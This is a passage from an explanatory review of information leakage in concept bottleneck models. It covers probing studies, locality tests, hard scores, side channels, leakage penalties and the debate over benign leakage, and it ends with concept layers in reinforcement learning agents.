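This may explain a puzzling result in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares simple classifiers given predicted concepts with classifiers given the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer, and scores the advantage of the predicted concepts from 0 to 1. A standard CBM's leakage score was 0.41 on photographs of celebrities and 0.18 on drawings of simple shapes, but only 0.10 on birds. If the true concepts already identify a bird's species, the predicted ones can't improve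 on them much.

### Probing for a bypass

To test for a bypass, Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM). They then froze each model and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the displayed scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, its head probably uses information that isn't in the scores. They also fitted a second probe on the rounded scores and a third on the CEM's embeddings.

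| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | none |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | none |

With per-image labels, the probe on the CEM's scores falls 15 points short of the model. The probe on its embeddings matches the model, so the embeddings contain the information missing from the scores, and a linear probe can extract it.

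The CBM's gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points are harder to interpret. Its head receives only the scores, so the gaps can't come from a bypass in the sense used here. The researchers note that part of the gap may arise because the head was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards. The CBM's gaps therefore roughly indicate the method's error. By comparison, the CEM's 15-point gap is clear evidence of a bypass, and its 7-point gap under class-level labels is weaker evidence.

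Other designs include an explicit bypass around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes models whose head computes $f(\hat c,\psi(x))$, where $\hat c$ contains the concept scores and $\psi(x)$ is a set of unnamed numbers computed from the input. The bypass is visible in the design, but measuring how much the model's output depends on it requires a test.

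The rounded scores show a limit to the remedy that Lockhart and colleagues favoured. Under class-level labels, rounding lowers accuracy by less than one point, because 112 yes-or-no answers that follow a species' standard list are still enough to identify the species. Even under per-image labels, the CBM's scores give 57% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for the true concepts. The CBM has no bypass, so the extra species information must be in the scores.

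### Limiting what the encoder can see

To find out where the extra information comes from, the researchers built a model whose parts they could change separately. The model usually used ResNet50, a standard image network, which let each concept score draw on the whole photograph. They then replaced ResNet50 with BagNet, in which each feature depends only on a small square patch. The score for a concept was its best match in any patch. They trained the encoders on class-level concept labels, with one exception, and again fitted a linear probe to the frozen scores.

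| What one feature can see | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55% |

Moving from the whole image, 224 pixels wide, to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by about 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Much of the species information in the original scores therefore came from a wider view than one patch. The drop at 9 pixels is weaker evidence about grounding, because a patch that small can't show the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing.

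Joint training, in which the encoder also learned from errors in predicting the species, raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The concept scores became more useful for identifying the bird even as they became less accurate measures of the concepts they were named after, although each feature still depended on only a small patch of the image.

The researchers found another source of species information in the way a standard CBM calculates its scores. The encoder describes the image with a list of numbers $g(x)$ and compares it with a learned list $w_j$ for each concept:

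$$s_j(x)=\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_j.$$

The angle $\theta_j$ measures how well the image matches the concept, while the length $\lVert g(x)\rVert$ affects all the scores. In a separate test, the researchers removed both lengths so that only the angle counted. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They concluded that the lengths carry species information. But removing the lengths also narrows the range of the scores, which may have made them harder for the head to use.

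These experiments don't show exactly how much each source contributes to a model's accuracy, because the researchers did not test every combination of settings and replacing ResNet50 with BagNet changes more than the patch size. The researchers take the closeness of 43% to the 37.5% that the true concepts support as a sign that the restricted scores contain about as much species information as the annotations. But two sets of scores can be equally informative about the species without containing the same information, so the researchers also checked where the scores came from.

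### Correct scores from the wrong part of the bird

With BagNet, one can trace a concept score to the patch that produced it. The bird dataset records where each body part is, so the researchers could measure how often the patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part. They counted only concepts that the model had correctly reported as present.

After training on class-level labels, the patch was near the right place for 80% of head and bill concepts, but for only 21% of wing concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. Many scores for other parts came from the head. Class-level labels are the same for every crow, so a model that recognizes a crow by its head can also get its tail right. Training on per-image labels raised the figures to 39% for wings, 46% for the body and 8% for tails, and lowered the figure for heads to 59%. So even when small patches limit how much of the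 bird can influence a score, the labels affect which part does.

The audit's last test can be run on any image model. The researchers blurred the body part that a concept describes and recorded the change in the concept's score. In the CEM, trained on class-level labels, the score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the displayed score would have seen almost no reason for the change.

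Part of this insensitivity could come from the sigmoid, which compresses differences between high logits, so the CEM's 0.034 isn't directly comparable with the BagNet model's average drop of 0.437, which is on a scale from −1 to 1. The contrast within the BagNet model is more informative. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by 0.135.

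### Locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, had already named the property that these tests examine "locality". A concept's local region is the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it, such as the pixels of the tail for "black tail". An encoder respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the concept's score. Like the saliency maps of Margeloiu and colleagues, a failure on this test does not prove that the score leaks.

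The researchers first tested encoders on pictures in which every position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so the encoders could not learn to infer one shape from another. All the encoders reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would alter its score the most. In networks with seven layers, such changes could move a score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of layers mattered more than the size of the image area that could affect a feature.

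This need not contradict the audit, where the visible area had the largest effect, because the two studies measured different things. Raman and colleagues looked for the worst change anyone could make, while the audit measured the species information that scores carry on ordinary photographs. When Raman's group covered up a shape in the same pictures, the seven-layer network's scores for that shape moved by 0.50 and its scores for the other shapes by 0.05. The network mostly used the right evidence, but carefully chosen pixels elsewhere could override it, so the networks did not confine a score to a patch as strictly as BagNet does.

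Covering parts of bird photographs gave a result closer to the audit's. Hiding the relevant part moved a standard CBM's scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part moved them by 0.107. For a CEM, the figures were 0.035 and 0.034. The encoder could infer a hidden tail from the head or body. In everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, hiding the object itself moved a standard CBM's scores more than hiding an unrelated object did (0.144 compared with 0.095).

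The researchers trace part of the problem to concepts that occur together. If nearly every black-winged bird in the training data also has a black tail, an encoder can predict a black tail from black wings with few errors, so training does little to correct this shortcut. Training on more of the possible concept combinations made the scores more consistent among pictures with the same true value.

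### New combinations of familiar concepts

An encoder that infers one concept from others should fail when those concepts stop occurring together. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SUB* by generating realistic pictures of known birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. In that example, a CBM returned exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Across 38,400 pictures, the researchers found that existing CBMs could not reliably detect the replaced attributes.

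In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) extended the test beyond real bird species to 50 types of computer-drawn birds, each defined by a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They kept ten types out of training, though every individual part still appeared in it. The system read the parts and named a type only if exactly one definition matched the readings.

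When a single network read all the parts from the whole picture, 93% of the types it named were wrong. It read each part correctly at least 94% of the time on familiar types, but its accuracy for tails fell to 26% on new ones. Its wrong answers were often the part that usually appeared with the others in training. When a separate network read each part from a close crop, only 0.4% of the named types were wrong.

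These results support the concern about labels raised in the audit. In the first version of the experiment, the networks that saw whole pictures also learned labels for parts that the pictures did not show. With a separate network for each part, 33% of the named types were wrong. Training only on visible parts, and ignoring parts that a locating program could not find, reduced this to 5.6%. The single network was still wrong 60% of the time after the same changes, so labels for hidden parts were only one cause of its errors.

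The experiment also does not fully fit the audit's account of the visible area. Crops three times as wide as the part contained nearly three other parts on average, but only 0.8% of the named types were wrong. Having other parts in view was therefore not enough to cause the failure, and Ngo and colleagues did not establish why training on the full picture made it so much worse. Crops also did not solve the problem on photographs of real traffic signs. They reduced the share of wrong answers for unfamiliar combinations of shape, colour and symbol from 99.8% to 67%, and most of the remaining errors came from misread symbols.

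### Names that training does not fix

Scores can also lose their meaning in ways that don't involve species cues. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) studied models in which both the encoder's last step and the head are linear. The concept layer multiplies an image network's features $z$ by a matrix $W_c$, and the head multiplies the result by $W_f$. The output, $W_fW_cz$, is the same as applying a single matrix $W=W_fW_c$ to the features. With enough concepts, the head can undo the concept layer's transformation.

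The researchers replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. In both cases the models still classified photographs from 100 categories with more than 85% accuracy, because the names have no effect on what the model can do. All the information still passes through the displayed scores, so this is not a bypass in the sense used here, although the researchers describe it as bypassing the concept layer.

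A complete list of concepts doesn't guarantee grounded scores either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a model to estimate the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The only two concepts were the chamber's volumes when full and after contracting, and a fixed formula gave the answer:

$$\text{share pumped out}=\frac{V_{\text{full}}-V_{\text{contracted}}}{V_{\text{full}}}.$$

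Volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres give a share of 50%, and so do volumes of 1.2 and 0.6. When the researchers trained the model only on the final share, it estimated the full chamber's volume at about 2 millilitres in every patient, although the true average was 92. Its estimates of the share were still about as accurate as those of a network without a concept layer. The model's head received only the two volumes, which completely determined the answer.

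This model was an extreme case because it had no labels for the volumes. But an earlier version, which also trained on the ratio of the two volumes, had the same fault. An accuracy check in relative units would have missed it, since the ratio was right. Training on labels in millilitres cut the average error for the full volume from 90 to 26 millilitres but raised the error in the pumped share by 0.4 percentage points. The original scores, unlike the leaky ones, contained too little information about their concepts.

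### What a correct score establishes

Suppose a CBM gives "black tail" a score of 0.98 for a crow whose tail is behind a branch. The score is correct, and if the head is linear and has no bypass, one can calculate exactly how much it adds to the total for "crow". The score is also good evidence that something in the picture usually goes with black tails, but not that the model detected a tail. It might be just as high for a rare crow with a white tail, where a separate tail score would be most useful.

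The same problem can arise with the agent that buys objects. Suppose it correctly gives "another seller is nearby" a score of 0.10. If rival sellers appeared only in city markets during training, the encoder may have learned to recognise cities instead of rivals. The score would then be right in every familiar market but wrong in a village with two sellers. Raising the score by hand would test only the head. To find out whether the agent would detect a real rival, the seller would have to put a second stall in the village and see whether the score changes.

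## Whether leakage can be removed or made harmless

Putting a second stall in the village would show the seller whether a score depends on the right evidence, but it would not repair the agent. To repair concept models, researchers have tried changing what the head receives or what the encoder learns, so that each score holds only the value of its concept. Others argue that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs the extra information, and that designers should keep it but prevent it from interfering when someone corrects a score.

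### Hard scores

The simplest repair is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head, which removes any differences of degree. Parisini and colleagues call a model a "hard CBM" only if it combines rounding with independent training, and they hold that such a model by definition can't leak. Independent training doesn't reward the encoder for adding information about the answer, and it prevents the head from learning a code hidden in the encoder's mistakes.

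Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as doubt about a blurred wing. Lockhart and colleagues recovered some of that uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off to see how much the result varies. Combining this method with hard scores raised accuracy on data with ambiguous concepts. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the concepts contained no information about the answer, as it should without leakage.

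*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that hard scores can still pass unintended information to the head through concepts irrelevant to the task. Saralajew and colleagues also argue that, under class-level labels, the 112 hard scores together can still identify the species, as their probe on rounded scores showed.

A list of hard scores can do this because each added yes-or-no score doubles the number of cases the list can distinguish. With $k$ scores, it can distinguish up to $2^k$ cases, so eight well-chosen scores, which allow 256 patterns, are enough to give each of 200 species its own. Rounding limits each score to one bit, but a list of 112 scores can still hold 112 bits, which allows about $5\times10^{33}$ patterns.

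Checking the scores one at a time can miss information that is present only in their combination. Suppose two scores are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when they differ. Knowing one score leaves the probability of "yes" at one half, even though the two scores together determine the answer.

The two positions on hard scores conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the scores with different things. Parisini and colleagues compare a score with its label. If a crow is labelled as having a black tail and the score is 1, the score adds nothing to the label, even when the tail is behind a branch. Saralajew and colleagues compare the score with what is visible in the photograph, and by that standard it has added general knowledge about crows. The fault is that the pattern of concepts no longer depends on seeing the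 parts it describes, not that it identifies a species, which is also how a field guide to birds works.

Even compared with the labels, "by definition" seems too strong, because the errors in a hard score can still leak information about the answer. If an encoder trained on per-image labels gives every crow a 1 for "black tail", even when the tail is hidden, that score will push the head's prediction toward "crow". Independent training and rounding remove the reward for such errors, but they can't guarantee that the errors are unrelated to the answer.

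### Side channels

Independent training with hard scores usually makes a model less accurate because, as Makonnen and colleagues explain, the encoder and the head can't exchange information during training. They also describe how Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez responded in 2022 by adding two things to the hard model. One is a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed yes-or-no values in which the model can learn whatever the listed concepts leave out. The other is autoregressive prediction, in which the encoder predicts the concepts in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones. After predicting black wings, for example, it can raise the probability of a black tail. When a person corrects one concept, the model uses random sampling to estimate what the correction implies for the others.

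The autoregressive part helps with corrections, because a person who corrects the model's predictions about the wings may not also have to correct those about the tail. The side channel lets information bypass the named concepts, and restricting it to yes-or-no values limits its capacity only if there are few of them. Eight such values would be enough to give each of the 200 species its own code, and the head could then ignore the named concepts.

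*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that side channels improve accuracy but make a model harder to interpret and intervene on. Parbhoo herself later criticised side channels in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024), on the grounds that the information in them is hard to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts. Ragkousis and Parbhoo proposed allowing leakage only where the named concepts are insufficient.

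### Confining leakage to part of a tree

The head is a decision tree, which sorts each example by yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The first tree learns only from true concept values, so its questions have the form "does the bird have a red crown?". Training stops dividing a group when a further split would leave too few examples in a leaf. Some leaves still contain several species because the available concepts can't separate them.

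The researchers then try to extend each leaf with a smaller tree. This second tree can use soft scores for the concepts that led to the leaf, after an adjustment that makes the encoder's confidence match how often it is right. It has the same minimum leaf size as the first tree. If it divides a group that the true concepts could not, the extra information must have come from the soft scores.

The gain from each new split measures the leakage. If a split divides a group of $n$ examples into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the uncertainty about the answer is $H$ in the original group and $H_1$ and $H_2$ in the new ones, then

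$$\text{leakage}\approx H-\frac{n_1H_1+n_2H_2}{n}.$$

Suppose a leaf holds 50 birds of each of two species, so the uncertainty about a bird's species is one bit. Splitting on a soft score produces one group with 40 of the first species and 10 of the second, and another with the reverse. Each new group has an uncertainty of 0.72 bits, so the split supplies 0.28 bits of information about the species.

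In one real case, the listed concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The smaller tree separated them by testing whether the encoder gave "solid breast pattern" a probability above 70%. A person can see that this step relies on how confident the encoder is and can choose to ignore it.

The tree limits leakage but gives up much of the accuracy that leakage provides. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, accuracy was 46.5% for the hard tree, 47.4% for the extended tree and 55.6% for a tree that could use soft scores from the start. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also extended hard trees with scores from jointly trained encoders. On a version of the handwritten digits with concepts such as length and thickness, this raised accuracy from 47.2% to 83.2% when the weight on the concept labels was small. The encoder's concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%.

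A smaller example with three digits shows where the extra accuracy came from. The first tree had 15 leaves. Scores from an independently trained encoder extended three of them, and scores from a jointly trained encoder extended six. In one leaf, the independent encoder's scores supplied 0.23 bits of information and the joint encoder's supplied 0.97 bits.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that the merged trees become hard to inspect on large datasets. The method also shows where information is missing, but not what that information is. If the agent that buys objects had such a head, a seller might find that bids for undamaged objects fall into two groups, divided at a score of 0.94 for "the object is undamaged". She would know that something outside the list affects the bid, but she couldn't tell from the tree that it is the owner's value.

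### Penalising the surplus

Almudévar and colleagues try to prevent the encoder from storing the extra information in the first place. Their minimal CBM adds a third term to the usual losses for the answer and the concepts:

$$L=L_Y+\beta\sum_j L_{C_j}+\gamma\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(S_j\mid c_j)\big).$$

For each score, the new term compares the distribution the encoder produces for the input, $p(S_j\mid x)$, with a distribution that depends only on whether the concept is present, $q(S_j\mid c_j)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first departs from the second and is zero when they are identical. If it is zero for every input, the score depends on the input only through the concept, which is the condition for a minimal score. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

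In the researchers' version, both distributions are bell curves with a variance of 1, so the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. The second is centred on 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and on −3 when it is absent.

Suppose the buying agent gives "undamaged" a score of 0.97 for one owner and 0.91 for another, which correspond to logits of about 3.5 and 2.3. If those are the centres of the encoder's bell curves, the penalties are 0.11 and 0.24, and both disappear only if the two centres move to 3. The random spread also hides small differences, so a head given one draw from either curve could identify the owner correctly only about 72% of the time.

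A minimal CBM also defines the value to use when correcting a concept. To mark a concept as present, a person sets its score to 3, the value training has associated with that concept, and doesn't need to use a percentile of the encoder's past outputs.

The researchers measured how much information about unlisted factors remained in the scores. Their measure was the share of uncertainty about such a factor that the scores remove for someone who already knows the listed concepts. In the first task below, a model had to name an object's shape from concepts that give little information about it. In the second, it had to name a bird's species from about half of the usual groups of attributes.

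| Model | Unlisted information, shapes | Correct shape | Unlisted information, birds | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive CBM with hard scores | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The standard CBM named shapes almost perfectly, although its concepts support only about 25% accuracy. Hard scores removed this advantage. The researchers measured before rounding and still found the unlisted information there, but the head could no longer use it. For birds, hard scores lowered accuracy by only two points, presumably because the listed concepts together provide a lot of information about the species.

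The weak penalty removed more than half of the unlisted information about shapes, but accuracy fell by only seven points. A small amount of leakage can therefore be enough for the task, and lower measured leakage doesn't mean the head has stopped depending on leaked information.

The strong penalty worked on simple generated images, where it also removed factors useless for the task that the standard CBM had partly kept. It was less effective on photographs. It left more than half of the unlisted information in place for birds, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it lowered the figure only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied data.

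The penalty reduced concept accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% for birds. Correcting many concepts in standard CBMs sometimes increased errors, while minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections.

The lower accuracy under a strong penalty is expected, because a model that uses only the list must do worse if the list leaves out something the task needs. Almudévar and colleagues regard the drop as a sign that the bottleneck works, but it may be a reason for someone who needs correct answers not to use the model.

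### The case for benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, starts from this difficulty. His first premise is that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, meaning that the input $X$ still carries information about the right answer $Y$ when the true value of every listed concept $C$ is known ($I(Y;X\mid C)>0$). A list without "scales", for example, isn't enough to identify reptiles reliably. Labeling every example is expensive, and designers rarely know beforehand which concepts a future task will need. Generating the lists with language models doesn't solve the problem, because models that use these lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

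His second premise is that people don't want to give up much accuracy for interpretability. He concludes from the two premises that the head needs task information that a pure record of the listed concepts could never contain. He calls any access to such information leakage, including access through a bypass.

The rest of the argument concerns when this extra information is harmless. Divide the numbers for each concept $j$ into a part $A_j$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual $R_j$, which stays the same. Write $R$ for all the residuals together, and $S_{-j}$ and $C_{-j}$ for the numbers and true values of all the other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

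$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)\quad\text{(sufficiency)},$$

$$I(Y;A_j\mid R_j,S_{-j})\approx I(Y;C_j\mid C_{-j})\quad\text{(localisation)}.$$

Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the information the task needs that the concept list leaves out. Almudévar and colleagues use the word differently, calling a score sufficient if it contains all the information about its own concept. Localisation requires the adjustable part to contribute as much to the answer as the true concept would, so that a correction acts on the information a person means to change.

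To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss. During training, the model also has to predict the answer after someone has set every listed concept to its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

Here $g(x\mid C:=c)$ means the encoder's output after those corrections, with the residual unchanged, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. With the usual log loss, the best possible head has an average loss of

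$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y\mid C)$, which depends only on the task and the concept list. It can lower the loss only by increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, which must be large for sufficiency to hold.

This proof assumes that corrections are already localised and that the head is flexible enough to find the best prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected numbers directly should be simpler than copying the same information elsewhere. In support, he trained an otherwise ordinary network with the intervention loss and no loss for predicting concepts. During training, he overwrote 22 of its inner numbers with concept labels. Afterwards, the network's own values for those numbers partly matched the concepts, and correcting them improved its answers.

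His main example is a hybrid CBM, which places unnamed numbers beside the concept scores. It had 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. He compared it with an independently trained CBM that had only the same 22 concepts. The hybrid identified the right species 73.3% of the time, and the independent model 47.6%.

Espinosa Zarlenga found that the hybrid and independent models scored concepts about equally well, with average ROC-AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bird with a concept gets a higher score for it than a randomly chosen bird without it. He also compared the five largest weights in each model's head for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two independent models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the intervention loss, the hybrid shared only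 2.01 with the independent model.

These results are strong evidence that a leaky model can have accurate concept scores and respond well to corrections. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models reach their answers in the same way, because it covers only the five largest weights, and the 500 smaller ones could together have a large effect. The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 points suggests that the unnamed numbers matter a great deal.

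Espinosa Zarlenga responds to this kind of concern by arguing that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions. This is true if the aim is to explain the right answer. But a person can use the displayed scores to recompute a strict CBM's output, including its mistakes, and can't do this for the hybrid. He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that critics should define interpretability so that others can test their claims. He doesn't resolve the concern that leakage could help a model exploit misleading patterns in its training data, which he regards as a problem for neural networks in general.

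Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be necessary. They add that judging whether it is benign requires knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the named scores still follow visible evidence. Neither condition tests for these two things.

### When a correct correction does harm

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored a paper that weakens the case for his own criteria. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can increase the average squared error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired.

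The proof uses one listed concept $C$ and one unlisted factor $U$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right answer is $Y=C+bU$, where $b>1$. The encoder's score for $C$ is occasionally wrong. The residual stores 1 if $U$ differs from the encoder's score and 0 if they are the same, so the head has to compare the residual with the score to recover $U$.

Suppose that $b=10$ and that $C$ and $U$ are both 1, so the right answer is 11. The encoder wrongly gives $C$ a score of 0. The residual is 1 because $U$ differs from this score. The head correctly decodes $U$ as 1 and returns 0 + 10 = 10, an error of 1. A person then corrects the score to 1, but the residual stays at 1, so the head now decodes $U$ as 0 and returns 1 + 0 = 1. The accurate correction has increased the error from 1 to 10 and the squared error from 1 to 100.

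If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, it falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits, but correcting every score raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. A larger $b$ increases the damage without affecting either condition.

In this example, the model is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after the correction, and only the size of the error grows. The word "any" in the theorem therefore requires a measure of error with no upper limit. The example is also stronger evidence against the two conditions than against the intervention loss, because a residual that stored $U$ itself would give perfect answers after correction, so training with that loss should favour it.

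The researchers tested the loss separately and found a more practical problem. The loss rewards good answers after someone has corrected every concept, but a person facing dozens of scores will usually correct only a few. She may change the wings to black and leave a wrong score for the tail, which gives the head a combination that was rare or absent in training. Verghese and colleagues call a correction harmful if it raises the average loss above what it was with no corrections. They distinguish harm after all concepts are corrected from harm after only some are.

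To reduce the second kind, they add a monotonic loss. Let $T$ be a set of concepts already corrected, $i$ the next one, and $\ell_T$ the loss on an example after the corrections in $T$. The new term is

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{T\cup\{i\}}-\ell_T)\big].$$

The penalty is positive when another correction makes the prediction worse, and zero otherwise. Training uses a random sample of sets and next corrections, since there are too many to try them all. The penalty can change the head and the residual but not the concept scores, so the model can't lower it by distorting the scores.

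In the bird experiment, the researchers drew 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained hybrid CBMs on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the model did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

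The remaining harm is therefore common but small. These figures are averages over many birds, however, so the harm to a single prediction could be much larger. The researchers also point out that the random orders may differ from those an expert would choose. Harm was greater when the list left out more of what the task needed, both for birds and in artificial data where the researchers controlled the importance of the missing concepts. This means corrections are least reliable in the models that most need leakage.

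### Who needs the missing part

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe features of the sample, such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may hide that information in the concept scores. They warn that a clinician can't properly supervise a recommendation based on hidden information, and that correcting a score might change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the score's medical meaning.

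Benign leakage could address the second concern. If the residual holds the information about spread and corrections don't change it, a clinician can correct the tumour's grade and get a better recommendation. That may be all she needs, especially if she has a scan that shows whether the cancer has spread. But a colleague who hopes to learn this from the model won't find it in the displayed scores, however accurate and correctable the model is.

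The seller is in the same position as the colleague. Suppose the buying agent is a hybrid whose named scores describe the object and the market, and whose input includes the owner's value. Its bid depends on that value, so sufficiency requires the residual to carry it. If the seller changed "undamaged" to 0, the bid would fall by a sensible amount. The agent would pass every test of benign leakage, but the owner's value, which she wants to know, would still be in the unnamed residual. A fully minimal CBM with the same named scores would not help her either, because the owner's value would no longer reach the head. The agent would bid the same whether the owner valued the object at 60 or 100.

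## What the concept layers of acting agents describe

The buying agent is an invented example, but researchers have built agents with concept layers for video games, simulated kitchens and small robots. Some of their concepts have names that sound like goals, such as "target" or "intention". A seller who hoped to read a buyer's goals from its scores would need to know what these names refer to.

In such an agent, the encoder $g$ scores the concepts in each observation $o$, and the head $f$ gives a probability for each possible action $a$:

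$$\pi(a\mid o)=f_a\big(g(o)\big).$$

Some designs add a residual $r(o)$ of unnamed numbers, as hybrid CBMs do, so the policy becomes $f_a(g(o),r(o))$. Labels are easier to obtain than they are for photographs, because a simulator tracks the position of every object and can supply the true value of most concepts.

### A target in a game of tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of defenders to keep attackers away from a goal area. An agent could tag an opponent that was close and in front of it, which removed that opponent from play. The attackers followed fixed strategies, sweeping along the left side, sweeping along the right side or moving at random.

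The defenders' concepts were the distance and angle to each opponent, whether an opponent was within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, and the "target", meaning the opponent to pursue. A program supplied the true values during training. For the target, it picked the nearest opponent and kept that choice until someone tagged that opponent, so that a defender would not alternate between two opponents at similar distances.

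One version of the model had all these concepts and no residual. Another had only the range, strategy and target concepts, plus a residual that training kept uncorrelated with the scores. The defenders won the following shares of simulated games.

| Players per team | All concepts, no residual | Three concepts and a residual | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 51% | 19% |
| 3 | 74% | 55% | 16% |
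| 5 | 78% | 32% | 31% |

The model without a residual did best, in part because the researchers had designed its concepts to be sufficient for the game. On real robots, it won only 25% of 20 games, but it won 95% when a program corrected its scores at every step. Corrections did not help the model with a residual, which had no distance or angle scores to correct.

"Target" comes closest to naming a goal, and it affects behaviour. When the researchers forced both defenders to have the same target, the defenders won less often. But the label depends only on where the opponents are and whom the defenders have already tagged. A defender rewarded for letting attackers through would get the same label in the same position, and its head would use the label differently. The concept was also largely unnecessary for winning. Without range, strategy and target, the model still won 80% of games with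 two players per team and 72% with three.

Niko Grupen's dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, the source of the kitchen agents described earlier, found something closer to a difference in goals. In a game of capture the flag, Grupen overwrote the concept scores of two agents on the red team and measured how their performance changed. One agent did worse only when he changed concepts about its own flag or the opposing attacker, so he identified it as a defender. Changes to concepts about both opponents and both flags affected the other agent, so he identified it as an attacker. He inferred these roles from how the agents responded to the changed scores, as no concept was named "defender" or "attacker".

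### What a readable policy revealed in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that play Atari games and let a person follow every step from the concepts to the action. The first concepts are the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed. In most of the experiments, a program that reads the game's memory supplied the list of objects, so nobody had to label anything. The agents had no unnamed residual. The researchers first trained a small neural network as the head and then copied its behaviour into a decision tree.

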